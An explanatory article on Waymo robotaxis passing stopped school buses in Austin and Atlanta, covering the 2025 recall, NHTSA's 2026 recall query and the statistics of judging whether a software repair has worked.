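The Austin school district had told Waymo on 20 November that the updates were not working. In its letter, Austin ISD (2025) demanded that the taxis stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until Waymo could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). She noted that the district had documented 19 incidents.

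CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to the district, Waymo refused to suspend service. Narrowing the ODD in this way would have prevented most encounters with Austin's school buses, but it would have removed about eight hours of service each school day. Waymo pointed instead to its overall safety record, which is relevant because some passengers would otherwise travel in cars driven by people. But the record covers all driving and doesn't show how the taxis compare with human drivers around school buses.

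Early in December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two taxis. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). Waymo said it had collected data on light patterns with the district and that its performance had improved materially since the update. The data collection suggests that Waymo was also examining how its taxis recognise the lights, but it doesn't establish that recognition errors caused any of the violations.

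The district's total had risen from 19 to 24 by mid-January. Five new cases in eight weeks, including the Christmas holidays, is a lower rate than 19 in the first three months of the school year. That supports Waymo's claim of an improvement, but only weakly, because nobody outside the company knows how many school buses the taxis met in either period.

Travis Pickford, an Austin police official, instead said that about 98% of those who received one such citation in the first semester did not receive a second. This compares individual drivers with a whole fleet, so violations per encounter would be a fairer measure. The statistic does show one disadvantage of a shared driving program. A person who gets a ticket can learn from it the same day, while every taxi in the fleet keeps the same fault until the company repairs it.

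The incident of 12 January shows that a repair can remove one cause of a failure and leave others. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, describes an empty taxi that stopped correctly for a bus in clear daylight. The taxi's software sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

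| Case | Why the taxi drove on | What the recall's change would do |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Waymo said that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the taxi's angle | Probably little, if the software didn't know that it had to wait |
| The 12 citations in the recall | The software concluded that the taxi was holding up a priority vehicle | Remove the conflict |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gave the wrong answer | Nothing, if that answer was the only cause |

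Waymo's explanation for Atlanta comes from ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the January case or the similar incidents in Austin. Based on the facts it has published, the November correction may have worked as intended and still not prevented the January pass. The taxi would have needed to recognize the signals better, or to follow a rule to wait whenever a school bus might be loading, regardless of the remote worker's answer.

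### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and closed its earlier investigation. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

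The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even though the majority came after it. The faulty version was widely deployed for about two months before the fix was complete, and the query opened almost a year afterwards. If there were ten incidents a month before the fix and three a month after it, the totals would be 20 and 36, so 64% of the incidents would have come after the fix despite a 70% drop in the rate. The real totals are confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, whose writers read the filing. The post also points out that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed, though it can lead to a new or wider recall.

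Waymo's reply is useful evidence because Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses. At that winter's rate of five violations in eight weeks, another 20 weeks of school would have led to about 12 more citations. Having none would be very unlikely by chance if the taxis still met as many buses. But the query is still open, the claim is Waymo's own, and it doesn't show which change helped. If later updates stopped the violations, the taxis may now be safe around school buses even though the recall's remedy was inadequate.

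### How many clean encounters are enough

Passing the known cases is a weak test of a repair. Suppose engineers replay the 12 cited encounters with the new software and the taxi waits in all of them. If those were a random sample of school-bus encounters, 12 successes would show only that the failure rate is below 22%, with 95% confidence. The actual evidence is weaker, because the engineers designed the repair with those 12 encounters in mind.

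By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3/0.001 = 3,000 encounters without a failure. With one failure, the number rises to about 4,700. Waymo's safety chief said in January 2026 that its taxis handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), so the fleet could collect 3,000 in about a week. At that volume, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean three illegal passes every week.

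The calculation assumes that each encounter is an independent draw from the situations the taxi will meet. Near-identical encounters break that assumption. Suppose the taxi fails at every stop where a hedge hides the bus's stop arm, and such stops account for 1% of encounters. The true failure rate is then 1 in 100, ten times the target. If the 3,000 test encounters took place at 3,000 randomly chosen stops, the engineers would almost certainly discover the fault. If they instead came from 100 visits to each of 30 stops, the chance that none of the 30 had a hedge is

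0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

The team would probably see 3,000 successes and report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but in this example the 3,000 encounters carry no more information than 30. The same problem limits what Waymo could learn from the car park test in Austin. The seven kinds of bus added some variety in lights and stop arms, but the test had no side street like the one in Atlanta unless somebody recreated it.

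An encounter should also count as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If the company's monitoring detects only half of all illegal passes, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like 1 in 2,000, and the team needs about 6,000 apparently clean encounters. As with miles, encounters from before a software update count only if the team can show that they still apply to the updated software.

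### What regulators require after release

ISO 21448 and UN Regulation No. 185 require monitoring after release, but neither specifies how many failure-free encounters a company needs before it can call a repair successful.

The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations. NHTSA relies largely on crash reports and recalls, and it can demand information from a manufacturer during an investigation. Its 2021 Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The order doesn't cover a taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, which helps explain why a media report prompted the 2025 investigation.

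For the construction-zone recall, NHTSA (2026) also requires Waymo to file eight quarterly reports and three annual ones. Such reports mainly record how many vehicles have received the remedy. This count is useful when owners have to bring their cars to a workshop, but Waymo owns its taxis and can update all of them within days. By that measure, the school-bus recall was complete on 17 November 2025, before most of the incidents that NHTSA has identified.

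Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it will answer NHTSA's questions and supports further discussion of recall procedures for software that changes over time. A more useful report on such software would give the number of school buses the taxis met, the number they passed illegally and the software version they were running.
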